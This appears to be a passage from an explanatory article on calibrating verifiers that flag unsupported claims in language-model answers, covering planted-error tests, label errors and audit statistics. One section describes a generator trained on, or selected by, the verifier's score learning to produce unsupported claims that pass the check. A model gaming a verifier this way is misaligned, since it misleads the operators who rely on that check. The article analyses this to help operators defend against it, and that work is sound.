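Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on filters that delete low-scoring claims. They gave each model a reference text that should be enough to answer the question, which removes retrieval errors. The references were Wikipedia pages for biographies, long answers for Natural Questions, and background notes written by gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, for maths problems. gpt-5-nano also split the answers into claims, labelled them and merged those the filter kept.

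Chen and colleagues compared three entailment scores with confidence scores from language models. One entailment score used the whole reference, while the other two combined verdicts on its separate sentences. The open models came from four families and ranged from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. Asking the language models for a numerical score worked better than asking for a yes-or-no answer, and averaging five responses helped, but asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help consistently. Larger models didn't reliably give better scores.

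The first robustness test compared two sets of data for calibrating the filter. One had 50 examples from Mohri and Hashimoto's data, written by GPT-4 and labelled by people. The other had 50 queries answered by the same open model that the test used. Calibrating on the GPT-4 examples often left the share of fully supported answers below the target, especially at strict targets and on maths.

Some entailment scores met the target with Qwen3-4B, but the filter deleted most of the true claims. The same scores missed the target with Llama-3.2-3B. The labeller apparently changed along with the generator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the generator's effect. The calibration sets are also small. With 50 examples, the threshold for a 95% target is the second-highest calibration value, so one unusual answer can change it a lot.

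In the second test, Chen and colleagues planted errors, which they call distractors. They had gpt-5-nano write a plausible false version of a chosen share of the true claims. They then asked the model whether it might have produced each false claim itself, and kept only the versions that passed. The filter's threshold came from answers without planted errors. As the share of planted claims rose from zero to 10%, 25% and 50%, the share of fully supported answers dropped sharply for all three scoring models tested and on all three data sets. On maths problems, it fell rapidly even at 10%.

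The planted claims outnumber the model's ordinary errors and may also be harder to detect. The larger number alone would break a whole-answer guarantee. If each unsupported claim independently has a 5% chance of surviving the filter, an answer with one such claim fails 5% of the time, and an answer with six fails about 26% of the time. The experiment shows that the guarantee is fragile, but not how many of the failures come from errors being harder to detect.

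Chen and colleagues then planted errors in the calibration answers too. With 25% planted claims in the test answers, calibrating on answers with 10% planted claims still left the filter below its target. Calibrating with 25% brought the filter back to its target but left many more answers empty. An operator wouldn't know the right share in advance, and guessing too high makes the filter delete even more claims.

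They report power, the share of true claims that the filter keeps, and sufficient correctness, the share of answers that still have enough correct information to resolve the question after filtering. If 80 of 100 original answers have enough and 40 still do after filtering, sufficient correctness is 40%. Conditional sufficient correctness divides by the 80 instead of the 100, which gives 50%, so answers that were inadequate from the start don't count against the filter.

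The conditional figure was never lower than the plain one in their results. This follows from the formula, since both measures have the same numerator and the conditional one has the smaller denominator, so it is not a sign, as they suggest, that filtering mostly preserves useful content. The conditional figure has to be judged by its size, because a value of 50% means the filter has ruined half of the adequate answers.

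### Errors in the calibration labels

A threshold can also be wrong from the start because the calibration labels are wrong. The two kinds of labelling error have opposite effects.

If annotators label supported claims as unsupported, high scores enter the calibration set and tend to raise τ. With 90 truly unsupported claims and a 10% tolerance, the rule sets τ at the 82nd lowest score. If the set also includes nine mislabeled supported claims, all scoring above the other 90, the rule sets τ at the 90th lowest of the 99 scores, which is the highest score among the truly unsupported claims. The detector then catches about 99% of unsupported claims instead of 90%, but it also flags more supported claims, which reviewers have to check.

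Errors that the labelling process misses are more dangerous. If it overlooks unsupported claims that are hard to detect, the calibration set contains only easy ones, so τ is too low and the detector misses more errors than the operator agreed to. Automatic labelling can easily cause this. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), a study of invented numbers in financial text, compared an automatic detector with the consensus of human annotators on 50 samples. For errors in the size of a figure, 95.1% of the detector's flags were correct, but it missed 46.6% of the errors.

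An operator who built a calibration set from such verdicts would see almost no wrong labels in it, but the set would represent only 53.4% of the errors. A threshold that catches 90% of the represented errors might catch only 48% of all errors, if every overlooked error scores above it.

The same reasoning applies to labels from a language model. The model in the earlier example labeled only 69% of the truly unsupported claims as unsupported. If a threshold catches 90% of those, its real catch rate is between 62% and 93%, depending on how many of the claims the model missed score below τ, and only human labels can narrow that range.

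Human labels also contain errors. Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 claims from biographies. The students agreed with each other on 73% of the claims, and gpt-5-nano agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model is about as good as one human annotator, which may be true. But at least one student was wrong on each of the 27% of claims where they disagreed, and labels this noisy can't confirm that 95% of answers are free of errors.

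### A generator that adapts to the verifier

A developer may use a verifier's score to improve the generator, either by training on the score or by keeping the highest-scoring of several drafts. Both methods select for claims that the verifier scores highly, including unsupported ones that it wrongly accepts.

Suppose an unsupported claim has a 10% chance of scoring above τ. If the generator writes ten versions and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that the kept version scores above τ rises to 65%, assuming that all ten are unsupported and their scores are independent. The verifier and the threshold haven't changed, but the new claims no longer resemble the calibration claims, which were written without this selection. Training can have a similar effect because the generator may learn phrasings that score well regardless of the evidence.

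Goo and colleagues name agents trained against the verifier as an open problem. Their program already involves a milder form of selection, because it looks for another passage before it flags a sentence. If 10% of unsupported sentences pass the first check and 10% of the rest pass with the new passage, the program flags only 81% of the unsupported sentences.

Recalibrating on the trained generator's output restores the guarantee for that version of the generator, though it may produce far more flags. If training continues, the new threshold soon goes out of date as well. A developer can keep a second verifier out of the training loop and compare the two verifiers' scores, but the second may share some of the first one's weaknesses, so human labels on recent output are a safer test.

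### Checking a system in use

Like the original validation, an audit of a running system needs a random sample of accepted claims as well as flagged ones, ideally labelled by people who can't see the scores.

Suppose a system writes 10,000 claims in a week and flags 600, and reviewers find that 270 of the flagged claims are unsupported. They also check 470 of the 9,400 accepted claims, one in 20, and find six unsupported ones. That suggests the system missed about 120, so its estimated catch rate is 270/390, or 69%. The estimate is rough because it depends on only six claims. The 95% interval for the number of misses runs from about 44 to 261, which puts the catch rate between 51% and 86%, still below the 90% that the operator wanted.

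How many unsupported claims does it take to tell a catch rate of 90% from one of 80%? Assume that the audit draws them at random from all unsupported claims, flagged or not. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the drop, the usual approximation is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a standard bell curve for 5% and 80%. Misses come in whole numbers, so the exact requirement is slightly higher. A convenient rule is to collect 100 unsupported claims and raise an alarm if the detector misses 16 or more. This rule has a 4% chance of a false alarm if the true catch rate is 90%, and an 87% chance of detecting a drop to 80%.

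If 5% of claims are unsupported, finding 100 unsupported claims requires labeling about 2,000 randomly chosen claims. Detecting a smaller drop in the catch rate, such as from 90% to 85%, requires about 250 unsupported claims, or 5,000 labels. An alarm doesn't prove that anything has changed since calibration, because with 99 calibration claims, the true catch rate could have been 83% from the start.

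The overall flag rate is much easier to monitor, but it can stay the same while the detector gets much worse. For example, a detector might catch 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flag 10% of supported ones. If 5% of claims are unsupported, it flags 14% of all claims. If the share of unsupported claims doubles to 10% and the catch rate falls to 50%, it still flags 14%, but misses rise from 5 to 50 per 1,000 claims.

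Operators should therefore use the audit labels to track the scores of supported and unsupported claims separately. A simple check is to count how many newly found unsupported claims score above the calibration set's 90th percentile, which should be about one in ten. In Goo and colleagues' SciFact test, 63% did, so a random sample of ten unsupported claims would probably have included about six above that mark, enough to raise suspicion. Changes this large show up long before an audit can measure the catch rate precisely.

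Some updates call for recalibration without waiting for an alarm. How much of the old labelling work remains useful depends on what changed.

| Change | Are the old labels still valid? | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, its prompt, precision or temperature | Yes | Score the labelled claims again and reset τ |
| Mix of topics | Yes, if each topic has enough labels | Reweight the topics or set τ for each one |
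| Retriever or number of passages | Only where the evidence is the same | Retrieve again, then relabel claims whose evidence changed |
| Claim splitter | Only for claims that stay the same | Split the answers again and label the new claims |
| Generator or its prompt | Yes, but for the old system's claims | Label a random sample of new output |

The first case takes almost no human time, so there is little reason to skip it. The last takes the most, and it recurs whenever a developer switches to a new model. Until the new labels are ready, the operator can raise τ or send a larger random share of accepted claims to reviewers, but neither comes with a guarantee.
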